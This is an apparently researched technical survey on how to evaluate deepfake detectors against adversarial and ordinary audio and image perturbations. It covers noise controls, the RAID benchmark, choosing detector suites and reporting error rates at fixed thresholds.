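*Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of a compression-based defence with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the original gradient gave it little useful information. *Fluently Lying* (2026), by contrast, reports that white-box attacks on an object detector had a strong effect while transfer attacks did almost nothing, which is evidence against gradient masking.

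These checks only help if people interpret them the same way. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code broke Sabre, a published defence. Sabre's developers replied that they had understood an "adaptive" attack to be one that picks the best of several options for each input. They had left attacks designed against Sabre itself for future work.

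After breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attack should cover the whole system, including any pre-processing, and use a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. For a deepfake detector, the score compared with the operating threshold meets this condition. At Zhou and Wang's threshold of 4.97, an attack that stops as soon as the "bona fide" output exceeds the "spoofed" one has not yet fooled the detector.

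### AutoAttack needs more than two classes

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning by the evaluator. It combines two many-step gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a search that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published image classifiers and, with a version that needed slightly more computation, in all but one case measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences.

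In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined. The two positions are compatible if AutoAttack sets a minimum standard and a tailored attack follows. *Obfuscated Gradients* and AutoAttack are still used together. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks a new defence for the former's warning signs and uses AutoAttack to compare white-box with black-box attacks.

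AutoAttack does not run unmodified on a two-class detector, however. One of its components uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i ≠ y.

Here z_y is the output for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest outputs. The denominator makes the loss independent of the outputs' scale, but a deepfake detector has no third output. The version AutoAttack uses by default also needs a fourth output. AutoAttack stops with an error on two-class data.

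Leaving this component out removes a safeguard against the rounding problem that made ResNet-20 look robust. Mahmood and colleagues instead kept only the numerator, which gives the difference loss in the table above. This loss depends on the scale of the outputs, so extreme outputs could in principle still cause rounding problems, but it worked on all their ballot classifiers. A paper that reports AutoAttack results for a deepfake detector should therefore state which components ran and what replaced the missing one.

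### Making budgets comparable

Even a well-tuned attack gives comparable results only if the changes are of similar size. Some attacks limit the change to each waveform sample, while others limit the change to each band of a spectrum. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) puts both on one scale:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(A_speech / A_change) decibels,

where each A is a root-mean-square amplitude, the square root of the average squared sample. Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested speech detectors from 35 dB, which they call near-clean, down to −5 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech.

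If a clip has an amplitude of 0.05 and an attacker changes every sample by 0.005, the limit that Kayhan and Yan used, the SNR is 20 log₁₀(0.05/0.005) = 20 dB. If the speaker is further from the microphone and the amplitude is only 0.01, the same limit gives 6 dB. Another attacker might be limited to raising each frequency band by 1 dB. Raising every band by that much multiplies the amplitude by 1.122, so the change is 12.2% of the speech amplitude and the SNR is 18.3 dB, however loud the clip is.

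| Speech amplitude | 0.005 at every sample | 1 dB in every band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0 dB | 18.3 dB |
| 0.01 | 6.0 dB | 18.3 dB |

The waveform limit is slightly stricter for the loud clip and far looser for the quiet one, so there is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of limit. Converting an altered spectrogram back to sound can also undo part of the change or add errors. Evaluators should therefore measure the change on the final recording that the detector receives. The June 2026 preprint on vocoder fingerprints shows the need for this, since two of its attacks had the same nominal limits but very different loudness.

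SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear. Raising every band by 1 dB only makes a recording slightly louder, yet it gives a worse SNR than adding hiss at 20 dB SNR. Matching the loudness of the two recordings first would fix this problem but not others, so SNR should be reported alongside another measure, such as listeners' ratings or a transcriber's word error rate. For images, *RAID* reports a structural similarity index on which identical pictures score 1. Its altered images average 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. *RAID* therefore avoids calling the changes imperceptible.

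The steps between the attacker and the detector can affect results as much as the attack budget. Mahmood and colleagues altered digital images of empty bubbles with a budget of 16/255, and the images fooled both the linear classifier and a small convolutional network every time. After printing, scanning and noise removal, the images still fooled the linear classifier every time but never fooled the network. The attack did not account for any of these steps, so an adaptive attack might have done better.

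Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the perturbation budget until the rate reaches 100%. Expressing the budget as SNR would let readers compare two speech detectors at the same distortion, even if the original studies chose different limits.

### Random noise and ordinary processing as controls

An attack may succeed because the change was tuned to fool the detector or because the input changed at all. Suppose a detector misses 5% of untouched fakes, 40% of fakes with random noise at 20 dB, and 45% of fakes attacked at 20 dB. Tuning accounts for only 5 of the 40 additional points. The detector is mostly vulnerable to noise, and training on noisy speech may fix much of that. Sen and colleagues lowered EERs by roughly 10 to 15 points at SNRs of 10 to 0 dB by fine-tuning the detectors' encoders. If random noise had raised the miss rate only to 6%, tuning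 would account for 39 of the 40 points.

The control noise should have the same energy as the attack and be added to the same clips. One draw per clip is enough to estimate the effect of ordinary noise. Carlini and colleagues propose trying at least 10,000 draws per input to check the white-box attack, which is faulty if it fails where random search succeeds. Random noise cannot replace the attack. If one change in a billion fools a detector, a million random tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

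Ordinary processing is a second control, because recordings in use pass through codecs, phone lines and editing software. Most evaluations still use clean recordings, so the tool *Proteus* (2026) was built to test speech detectors with about 110 variants of such processing in 11 categories, from compression and reverberation to background music. It discards combinations that make the speech too hard to understand or change the speaker's voice too much. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), the effects of simple pitch shifting and added noise vary by detector and dataset, so each detector needs its own control run.

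The control should go through the same processing as the attack, but without the adversarial change. If an attack converts speech to a spectrogram and back, the control should do the same and alter nothing in between. Genuine speech needs the same processing as the fakes, as in Alavi's check with filtered genuine speech. Such choices can reverse a result, as happened in Lee's comparison of monitors once the harmless clips were processed.

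### The RAID image benchmark

Evaluators can give every detector the same altered inputs instead of attacking each one separately. *RAID*, by Hicham Eddoubi, Jonas Ricker and colleagues, does this for image detectors. It starts from 4,800 real pictures and 19,200 fakes, which four text-to-image models generated from the real pictures' captions. Three attacks at three budgets turn these 24,000 images into 216,000 altered ones. (An unrelated benchmark for machine-written text is also called RAID.)

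The attacks raise the average loss of seven detectors at once. Three use CLIP, two are based on the convolutional network ResNet-50, one uses a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and one judges patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the detectors to make sure they worked well enough on unaltered images.

*RAID* reports the relative fall in AUC, which it calls the "attack success rate", although it is not a share of inputs. If the AUC drops from 0.99 to 0.26, the fall is about 74%. For a detector that starts near 1, a fall of 50% means that it does no better than chance, and a larger fall means that it tends to rate real images as more suspicious than fakes. Most speech attacks alter only the fakes, but the attacks in *RAID* alter real images too, which can push the AUC lower.

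Before building the final dataset, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector separately and tested the results on all seven. The table gives the fall in AUC at 16/255, rounded to whole percentages. For the last row, they tuned the attack on the six detectors other than the target.

| Tuned on | CLIP 1 | CLIP 2 | CLIP 3 | ResNet 1 | ResNet 2 | ConvNeXt | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
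| CLIP 1 | 100 | 95 | 92 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 28 |
| CLIP 2 | 89 | 94 | 78 | 4 | 4 | 52 | 32 |
| CLIP 3 | 95 | 92 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| ResNet 1 | 8 | 41 | 10 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 59 |
| ResNet 2 | 2 | 35 | 7 | 93 | 100 | 66 | 57 |
| ConvNeXt | 17 | 27 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 97 | 35 |
| Patches | 1 | 19 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| The other six | 98 | 94 | 87 | 87 | 74 | 78 | 55 |

Attacks tuned on a single detector always leave at least one other nearly unharmed. They transfer well among the CLIP detectors and between the two ResNets, but hardly at all from CLIP to ResNet. Transfer can also be one-sided. Images tuned on ResNet 1 cut ConvNeXt's AUC by 91%, but images tuned on ConvNeXt cut ResNet 1's AUC by 8%. Attacks tuned on six detectors at once strongly affect every target, so the attacker does not need to know the target's family.

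The CLIP 2 column contains two of the warning signs described above. Images tuned on CLIP 1 did slightly more damage to CLIP 2 than the direct attack on CLIP 2 (95% against 94%). The direct attack also got weaker as the budget grew, from 96% at 8/255 to 92% at 32/255. It ran for only ten steps, which suits transfer because longer attacks tend to overfit the source. The direct results for CLIP 2 therefore understate its worst case, though the difference is small for a detector that has already failed.

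As a control, Eddoubi and colleagues added random noise with the same limit per pixel as the attack. Averaged over the seven detectors, the noise lowered the AUC by 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the budget, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% for the attack. The match was imperfect because the noise values follow a bell curve cut off at the limit, which gives the noise about half the energy of a change that uses the full limit at every pixel. Stronger noise would probably lower the AUC more, but the gap is wide enough that tuning must explain most of the attack's effect.

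They then tested the finished dataset on nine detectors that had played no part in the attack. Four were simple classifiers that they trained on existing image encoders, and the other five came from other research groups. At 16/255, the results were:

| Unseen detector | AUC, unaltered images | AUC, altered images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% |
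| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |

Every detector got worse, but most dropped much less than the seven in the earlier test, probably in part because most of those seven were closely related to the six detectors used for tuning. For the first three detectors in this table, the drop is no larger than the one random noise caused in the original seven. *RAID* reports no noise control for the nine, so the tuned change may have caused little of the drop for those three, but it clearly mattered for OmniAID and DDA.

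The commercial test used only 50 fakes, each in an unaltered and an altered version. Sightengine's detector caught 33 of the unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones, which shows a serious weakness. Hive's caught 30 unaltered and 22 altered fakes, a net change of eight images. Neither test had a noise control.

### Fixed inputs or a direct attack on each detector?

A fixed set of images has large practical advantages. Every detector faces the same images within the same budget. The evaluator doesn't need skill in tuning attacks or access to the detector's gradients, and so can test commercial products. Eddoubi and colleagues ran the attack in about eight hours on one graphics processor, and testing a detector then took less than an hour.

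They describe the benchmark as a necessary but not sufficient test. Each altered image lies within the budget, so any image that fools a detector proves that an attack within that budget can succeed. A large fall in AUC is therefore strong evidence against robustness, provided that random noise does not cause a similar fall. If a detector withstands the set, that shows only that these particular changes failed. The patch-based detector was the most resistant of the seven when the attack was tuned on the others, and its AUC still fell by 55%. A direct attack reduced its AUC to zero.

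The ranking also depends on the attack used to make the set. At 8/255, the standard attack tuned on the other six detectors cut the AUC of ResNet 2 by 54%. An attack designed to transfer better, tuned on the same six detectors with the same budget, cut it by 94%. At 32/255, however, this second attack cut the AUC of CLIP 3 by 71%, while the standard attack cut it by 89%. Four of the seven detectors also crop each image first, which discards about 23% of the altered pixels, so the networks receive different inputs even when the detectors are given the same images.

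At 16/255, the CLIP detectors' AUC fell by 45% to 67% when the altered images were saved as JPEGs, compared with 87% to 98% when they were not. JPEG compression made less difference to the other detectors. All these falls are measured against images without JPEG compression, so the figures for JPEGs include any damage from the compression itself.

A public set also loses value over time, because developers can train on it and new image generators make its fakes less representative. Eddoubi and colleagues plan regular updates to keep up with new generators. Tuning on several detectors at once also requires gradients from all of them, which limits the choice of sources.

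Direct attacks come closer to the worst case, but their results depend on how well the evaluator tunes each one. Giving every detector the same number of steps doesn't fix this, because ten steps may be plenty for one and too few for another. It is fairer to use the same inputs, the same limit on changes to the final recording or image, and the same definition of success for every detector, and to improve each attack until more steps and restarts stop helping. The loss and the treatment of the front end may have to differ between detectors. The fixed set can come first, because a detector that clearly fails it is already shown to be vulnerable without an elaborate attack. A claim that a detector is robust, or more robust than another, also requires the direct attack.

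## Which detectors belong in an evaluation suite, and how many are enough?

An evaluation suite is the set of target detectors on which someone tests an attack or a defence, and the choice of detectors can decide the result. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) put fake speech through a high-pass filter, which removes the low frequencies. The share of fakes that RawNet2 caught fell from 93% to 18%, while the share caught by RawGAT-ST, the direct predecessor of AASIST, fell only from 98% to 90%. A paper that tested only one of these detectors would have reported either a severe weakness or almost none, depending on which it chose. The results differed this much even though the two detectors are closely related. Both start from sinc filters, as AASIST does, according to *Experimental Study* (2024), a comparison of speech detectors.

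### Three suites of speech detectors

Müller and colleagues tested nine detectors. Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested ten in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, and Kutub Uddin and colleagues tested twelve in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*.

| | Müller and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Uddin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Six open, three commercial | Five purpose-built, five based on pretrained encoders | Six that take raw audio, six that take spectrograms |
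| Reason for choosing them | Public weights (open detectors), established vendors (commercial ones) | Used in an earlier comparison | Open code, good past results, varied designs |
| Training | By each developer | On one dataset, WaveFake | On three datasets, with the same settings |
| Changes to the audio | 17 ordinary edits | 18 ordinary edits | Four ordinary edits, four optimised attacks |

Ordinary edits include added noise, echo, pitch shifts and compression. The first version of Li and colleagues' study, from March 2025, used sixteen edits. Müller and colleagues call theirs "attacks", but neither group tuned any edit to mislead a detector, so their results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness. The results do measure how differently detectors react to the same edit.

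On unaltered speech, nine of the ten detectors that Li and colleagues tested had an EER below 1.3%, and the tenth, RawNet2, had 5.8%. None withstood every kind of edit. An echo delayed by 0.1 seconds reduced accuracy to 56% for a wav2vec 2.0 detector, 82% for a HuBERT detector and 90% for a Whisper detector, so a suite should not treat "pretrained encoder" as a single kind of front end. The detector built on the Wav2Vec2-BERT encoder coped best with noise but was one of the two that did worst when software corrected the pitch to a musical scale.

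The suites also gave different results for a detector they appear to share, a light convolutional network (LCNN) with LFCC features. Li and colleagues found it fairly resistant to high-pass filtering, but in the suite of Müller and colleagues, high-pass filtering cut the share of fakes it caught from 85% to 20%. The two copies were trained on different speech, and the filters had different settings. Both differences are possible explanations, and the name of the architecture would not have predicted either result.

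Of the three, only Uddin and colleagues report adversarial results. The table gives the AUC of their six raw-audio detectors, averaged over five datasets (0.5 is chance).

| Raw-audio detector | Unaltered | Median filter | Many-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| R2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| R3 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| R4 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| R5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
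| R6 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

The many-step attack defeated all six detectors, so testing almost any one would have given the right impression of it. The median filter, which smooths the waveform, ruined the performance of R3 and R4 but improved that of three others. Only R2 had an AUC close to the filter's average of 0.59. Nobody could have known before running the tests which of the two changes needed the larger suite.

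The spectrogram results are less reliable. If a detector's EER is e, its AUC must lie between (1 − e)² and 1 − e², because the curve that defines the AUC must pass through the point where both error rates equal e. For one spectrogram detector under the many-step attack, the study reports an EER of 0.24 and an AUC of 0.51, but that EER requires an AUC of at least 0.58. Several other pairs of EER and AUC values fail the same check. On ASVspoof 2024, each spectrogram detector also has identical results under all four optimised attacks, which is very unlikely for four different methods. The study therefore can't show whether raw-audio or spectrogram detectors are more robust.

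### A detector must work before its failure means anything

Results under attack are informative only if the detector works on unaltered data. On ASVspoof 2024, the average EER in Uddin and colleagues' suite before any attack was 43% for the raw-audio detectors and 41% for the spectrogram detectors, where guessing gives 50%. An attack can make these detectors only slightly worse on this dataset, yet they still count towards the suite's twelve.

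A weak detector can also look robust. On unaltered recordings from MLAAD, a multilingual dataset, the LCNN that Müller and colleagues tested recognised 98% of the fakes but 0% of the genuine speech, because it labelled nearly everything fake. It therefore still caught 97% of the fakes with an echo and 99% of those with the high frequencies removed. Restricting the attack success rate to fakes that the detector caught before they were altered does not help, since it caught almost all of them. Random noise even improved the detector overall, raising its accuracy on genuine speech to 79% while lowering its accuracy on fakes to 40%.

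Evaluators should therefore set maximum error rates in advance for genuine speech and for fakes, measured at the operating threshold on the data they will attack. If the limit were 20% for each, all six open detectors in the DeePen suite would qualify on ASVspoof 2019, but only RawGAT-ST and SSL-AASIST would qualify on MLAAD.

The choice of data matters because many detectors are specialists. The image detectors that Mamede and colleagues trained on one kind of fake averaged an AUC of 93.1% on that kind, far above the average for all 60 detectors on a mixture. A specialist can belong in a suite if the attack uses the kind of fake it was trained on.

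Dropping weak detectors can make a suite less varied. Without the LCNN, for example, the DeePen suite has no purely spectral front end on MLAAD. Retraining a weak detector keeps the suite varied, and RAID, an image benchmark, did this with four of its detectors. Researchers should decide whether to drop or retrain a detector before they see any attack results, because otherwise it is easy to remove the detectors that contradict the claim.

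### Choosing detectors by coverage

The choice starts from the claim. A paper about AASIST needs several copies of AASIST, while a paper about speech detectors in general needs a suite that covers whatever could change the result from one speech detector to another. Five properties have done so in the studies discussed so far:

- **Front end:** fixed spectral features, sinc filters or a pretrained encoder, with more than one encoder if the claim covers them.
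- **Back end:** for example a recurrent, convolutional or graph-attention network.
- **Pretraining:** the data and task, and whether two detectors started from the same weights.
- **Training data:** above all, whether it included the speech generators used in the test. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that detectors trained on ASVspoof5 resisted attacks made with the generator VITS relatively well, and they attribute this to the VITS speech in that dataset.
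- **Training run:** the random seed and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

With two options for each property, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Six detectors are enough to change each property once, if the evaluator picks a reference detector and adds five others that each differ from it in one respect. In practice some properties change together, since a pretrained encoder brings its pretraining with it. A suite for a general claim about speech detectors could look like this:

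| Detector | Front end | Back end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Sinc filters | Graph attention | Reference |
| AASIST, two more seeds | Sinc filters | Graph attention | Measure variation between training runs |
| AASIST, other training data | Sinc filters | Graph attention | Change the training data |
| RawNet2 | Sinc filters | Recurrent | Change the back end |
| SSL-AASIST | XLS-R | Graph attention | Change the front end and pretraining |
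| LCNN | LFCC | Convolutional | Add a spectral front end |
| Whisper-based detector | Whisper and cepstral features | Convolutional | Add an unrelated encoder |

The last two rows differ from the reference in several ways, so they can't explain a difference. They are there to find exceptions.

Changing one property at a time can miss cases where the effect of one property depends on another. In Dehdashtian and colleagues' tests with VITS speech, the front end mattered greatly for detectors trained on ASVspoof5 and hardly at all for those trained on VoxCelebSpoof. A suite that varied the front end on only one of these datasets would have found a large effect or almost none, depending on the dataset. Where two properties might interact, the evaluator should test all four combinations.

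Another option is to choose six detectors so that, for any two of the five properties, every combination of options occurs at least once. Software testers call this pairwise coverage. It is better at finding bad combinations but worse at identifying which property is responsible.

### Near-matched pairs

RawNet2 and AASIST have the same kind of front end, and AASIST and SSL-AASIST have nearly the same back end. If an attack affects RawNet2 and AASIST differently, the most likely cause is the back end. If it affects AASIST and SSL-AASIST differently, the most likely cause is the front end. Panariello and colleagues used Malafide filters of 257 coefficients to attack all three detectors directly, with each detector tested alone and in combination with a speaker verification system. The table gives the EERs under attack.

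| | RawNet2 | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 21.5% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| With speaker verification | 7.0% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

For the detectors alone, changing the back end made a difference of 11.8 points and changing the front end made a difference of 2.9 points. With speaker verification, the differences were 4.2 and 9.6 points, and RawNet2, which had done worse than AASIST, did better. The pairs therefore show which part matters more only for a given attack and a given way of measuring the damage.

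Each figure also comes from a single trained detector. In Alavi's study, the EER of SSL-AASIST under a similar attack had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across seeds. If all three detectors vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.1 × √2 ≈ 5.8 points even when the designs are equally robust. The 11.8-point difference is about twice that, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the 2.9-point difference could easily be chance. Averaging k runs of each design divides the standard deviation by √k, so each design would need 16 runs for a 2.9-point difference to equal two standard deviations.

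The experiments that introduced SSL-AASIST show how repeating training can change a conclusion even without an attack. Tak and colleagues trained each version three times. In the best runs, their extra attention layer reduced the sinc version's EER on ASVspoof 2021 LA from 11.47% to 8.73%. The average EER fell only from 11.95% to 11.61%, so most of the apparent gain came from one good run.

The pairs are also less closely matched than their names suggest. RawNet2 and AASIST differ in their sinc layers too. Switching from AASIST to SSL-AASIST also meant using a smaller batch size, a learning rate a hundred times lower, and an encoder that, according to *Spoofing attack augmentation* (2023), had been trained on 437,000 hours of genuine speech.

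Some pairs of detectors are more closely matched. RawGAT-ST and AASIST have the same encoder and first graph layers but combine the graphs differently. Jung and colleagues also made a small AASIST with the same layout but 85,000 parameters instead of 297,000, and comparing it with the full model would isolate the effect of size. Training each model several times still matters for such pairs. The EERs of Jung and colleagues' RawGAT-ST copies on unaltered speech ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% depending on the seed, while the average EERs of RawGAT-ST and AASIST differed by only 0.26 points.

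### Four pipelines from a competition

An early study of deepfake video shows what happens without matched pairs. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) attacked four detectors from the three winning teams of the public DeepFake Detection Challenge. Each detector finds and crops the face in a video frame, then passes it to a classifier. The table shows the attack success rates.

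| Tuned on (classifier, face finder) | EfficientNet-B7, Selim | EfficientNet-B7, NTech Lab | Xception, WM | EfficientNet-B3, WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, MTCNN (Selim) | 100% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 38.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7, DSFD (NTech Lab) | 94.0% | 100% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Xception, RetinaFace (WM) | 13.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3, RetinaFace (WM) | 21.0% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 100% |

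Neekhara and colleagues showed that attacks could transfer between realistic systems, but sharing a classifier does not seem to fully explain when they do. Attacks transferred readily between the two detectors with the same classifier (59.5% and 94.0%) and much less often between the two with the same face finder (12.0% and 22.0%). However, attacks tuned on Selim's detector did almost as well against Xception (57.0%) as against the other EfficientNet-B7.

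The attacks also varied in strength. Each one stopped as soon as it fooled its source detector, and NTech Lab's detector required larger changes to fool. The largest pixel change averaged 0.013 for that detector and between 0.005 and 0.007 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks made on NTech Lab's detector may have transferred best simply because they were stronger.

Mamede and colleagues point out that the classifier, face extraction, preprocessing and augmentation varied together, so the study could not isolate the reason for any difference. Four detectors would have been enough to separate the effects of the classifier and face extraction, if each of two classifiers had been paired with each of two face extraction methods and everything else had been kept fixed.

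### Five detectors on one encoder

Detectors that share a pretrained encoder add less evidence to a suite than detectors built on different ones. Suppose that 30% of encoders have a weakness that some attack exploits, and that every detector inherits the weakness of its encoder. The probability that five detectors on independently chosen encoders all resist the attack is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so five passes would be fairly strong evidence that the weakness is rare. If all five share one encoder, the probability is 70%, the same as for a single detector.

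Inheritance is probably only partial, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. Survey statisticians estimate how much information related observations carry with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two members of the same group. Five detectors are worth five if ρ is 0, about 1.7 if ρ is 0.5, and one if ρ is 1. For attacks on detectors built on XLS-R, none of the studies discussed here has measured ρ. It could also vary between attacks, as the benefit of shared pretraining did for the sixty image detectors.

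An evaluation suite can reasonably include several detectors that share the XLS-R front end. Most of the leading open speech detectors use XLS-R, so a suite with five of them may represent current practice better than one split equally between XLS-R and LFCC. They are also the right choice for comparing back ends. An evaluator who includes them should report them as a group, so that five successes against XLS-R detectors do not outweigh two failures against detectors with other front ends.

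### How many detectors are enough?

Let q be the share of all detectors in some population that would fail under an attack, where "fail" has a definition fixed in advance, such as an attack success rate above 10%. An evaluator who draws n detectors at random sees no failures with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Values of q that make this probability less than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean result. The 95% upper bound on q is therefore

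q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Detectors tested, none failing | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even under ideal conditions, if all ten detectors in a suite resist an attack, a quarter of all detectors could still fail against it. If one of the ten fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 39%. When none fail, the bound for a large suite of n detectors is roughly 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many detectors.

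Real suites violate the formula's main assumption, that detectors are drawn at random. There is no complete list of detectors to draw from, and the evaluators described above chose detectors with public code or weights, or competition winners. Suites also share popular detectors. DeePen and the suite of Li and colleagues both include RawNet2, RawGAT-ST and an LCNN with LFCC features, so together they cover fewer designs than the sum of their totals. The true uncertainty may be larger than the table indicates, and no formula can calculate the difference.

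A suite chosen for coverage deliberately over-represents unusual designs, so it is better than a random sample at finding exceptions but unsuitable for estimating the share of detectors that fail. A random sample of current speech detectors would consist largely of those based on wav2vec 2.0 or related models, and would be good for estimating how a typical detector behaves. An evaluator with enough detectors to choose from can combine the two methods by grouping the detectors by front end and sampling at random within each group.

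The number of detectors needed therefore depends on the claim. One is enough to show that an attack can succeed. For a defence claimed to work across speech detectors, a sensible minimum is one competent detector for each kind of front end the claim covers, a matched pair for each property the paper offers as an explanation, and repeated training runs for the most important comparisons. The example suite above has six designs or training sets and eight trained detectors. Adding an unfamiliar front end would probably be more informative than adding four more detectors with XLS-R.

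### Cost, ageing and closed systems

Even eight detectors take a lot of work to attack well, but testing them in the right order can reduce it. Since a single failure refutes a general claim, a team should begin with the detector that differs most from the one used to develop the defence. If the defence fails there, the team can narrow its claim to the front ends where it works. The team can also screen the whole suite with fixed inputs, which takes little work, and then run careful direct attacks only on the detectors that pass.

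A public suite gradually becomes easier to beat. When Müller and colleagues retrained a version of SSL-AASIST on their own 17 edits, its average accuracy on edited speech and unaltered controls rose from 82.0% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on high-pass-filtered speech rose from 50.8% to 85.7%. The retraining is useful, but the same edits no longer test how the detector handles an unfamiliar change.

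A team can also overfit to the suite without training on it, by trying many variants of a defence. If a useless defence has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 independent variants has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Keeping one or two detectors out of development and using them only once, in a final test, guards against this. Replacing old detectors keeps a suite current, but results from before and after the change are comparable only if some detectors stay the same.

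Many people rely on commercial detectors, which a suite of open models may not represent. The three commercial systems tested in DeePen recognised at least 95% of the unaltered genuine speech and 96% of the unaltered fakes from ASVspoof 2019. After high-pass filtering, System I caught more of these fakes than System II (69% against 57%), but it caught fewer of the fakes from MLAAD (13% against 81%).

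Müller and colleagues withheld the vendors' names because of confidentiality agreements, so readers can't repeat the comparison or find out whether a vendor has since fixed the problem. Outsiders also can't see a closed detector's front end or compute its gradients, which rules out matched pairs and white-box attacks. Closed detectors are therefore most useful as a final check on whether a result from open detectors extends to products.

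Such checks need enough clips. Li and colleagues tested ElevenLabs' detector, which recognises only speech from the company's own generator, with ten clips for each edit and severity. AudioDec, a neural audio codec, defeated it on six of the ten, counting "uncertain" verdicts as failures. With so few clips, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 26% to 88%. Changing the speed of the speech exposed a clearer weakness, defeating the detector at every severity they tried.

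A company that runs one detector needs others mainly to generate transfer attacks, because an attacker without access to the company's model would probably start from a public one. For that purpose, it should choose public detectors that resemble its own, especially any built on the same pretrained encoder.

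## Which figures should be reported, and how should they be combined?

Testing a suite produces a score for every combination of detector, attack and input, and the evaluator has to reduce these scores to a few numbers. The same detector can look sound or broken depending on the method, starting with how the evaluator sets the threshold that turns each score into a verdict.

### Errors at a threshold fixed in advance

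The EER relies on a threshold chosen with the test labels, so Zhou and Wang also counted errors at a threshold of 4.97, which they set on familiar speech and kept for two other datasets. They summarized these errors with the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of genuine speech rejected and the share of fakes accepted.

| Dataset | EER | Genuine speech rejected at 4.97 | Fakes accepted at 4.97 | Half total error rate |
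|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA (familiar) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

On In-the-Wild, the detector still ranks most genuine clips above most fakes, but most genuine clips now score below the threshold of 4.97. The exact threshold hardly matters. Any value from 4.97 to 5.44 balances the two error rates on the familiar data about equally well, and 5.44 gives a half total error rate of 40.2% on In-the-Wild.

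An obvious repair is to rescale the scores, but Zhou and Wang proved that this cannot change the EER. Let g be any strictly increasing function, such as doubling a score and adding 3. Then for every threshold τ,

s(x) ≥ τ exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(τ).

The rescaled detector with threshold g(τ) accepts the same clips as the original with threshold τ. Both detectors therefore have the same possible pairs of error rates, including the pair in which the two rates are equal. This holds for any detector and any data, however g was chosen.

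Rescaling can still change the errors at a fixed threshold. In one repair, Zhou and Wang treated the top quarter of the unlabelled scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and used these guesses to recalibrate all the scores. On In-the-Wild, the share of genuine speech rejected fell from 78.7% to 47.3%, the share of fakes accepted rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the EER stayed at 11.18%. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, where 96% of the clips are fake, even the top quarter was mostly fakes, and the same repair made the detector accept everything. Four other repairs can change the order of the clips, so the proof does not cover them. The best of them lowered the EER on In-the-Wild only to 11.09%, and the worst raised it to 60.16%.

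Zhou and Wang point out that the proof holds for every detector, but that the error rates come from one set of trained weights and, for the two ASVspoof datasets, from subsets of the public data.

They ran no adversarial attacks, but an EER under attack has the same weakness. Suppose five genuine clips score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, five fakes score −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the detector accepts clips that score above 3.5. An attack then raises every fake's score by 4 points, to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The EER is 0% before and after the attack, because a threshold of 5.5 would still separate the two groups. At the detector's threshold of 3.5, however, two of the five fakes now pass as genuine.

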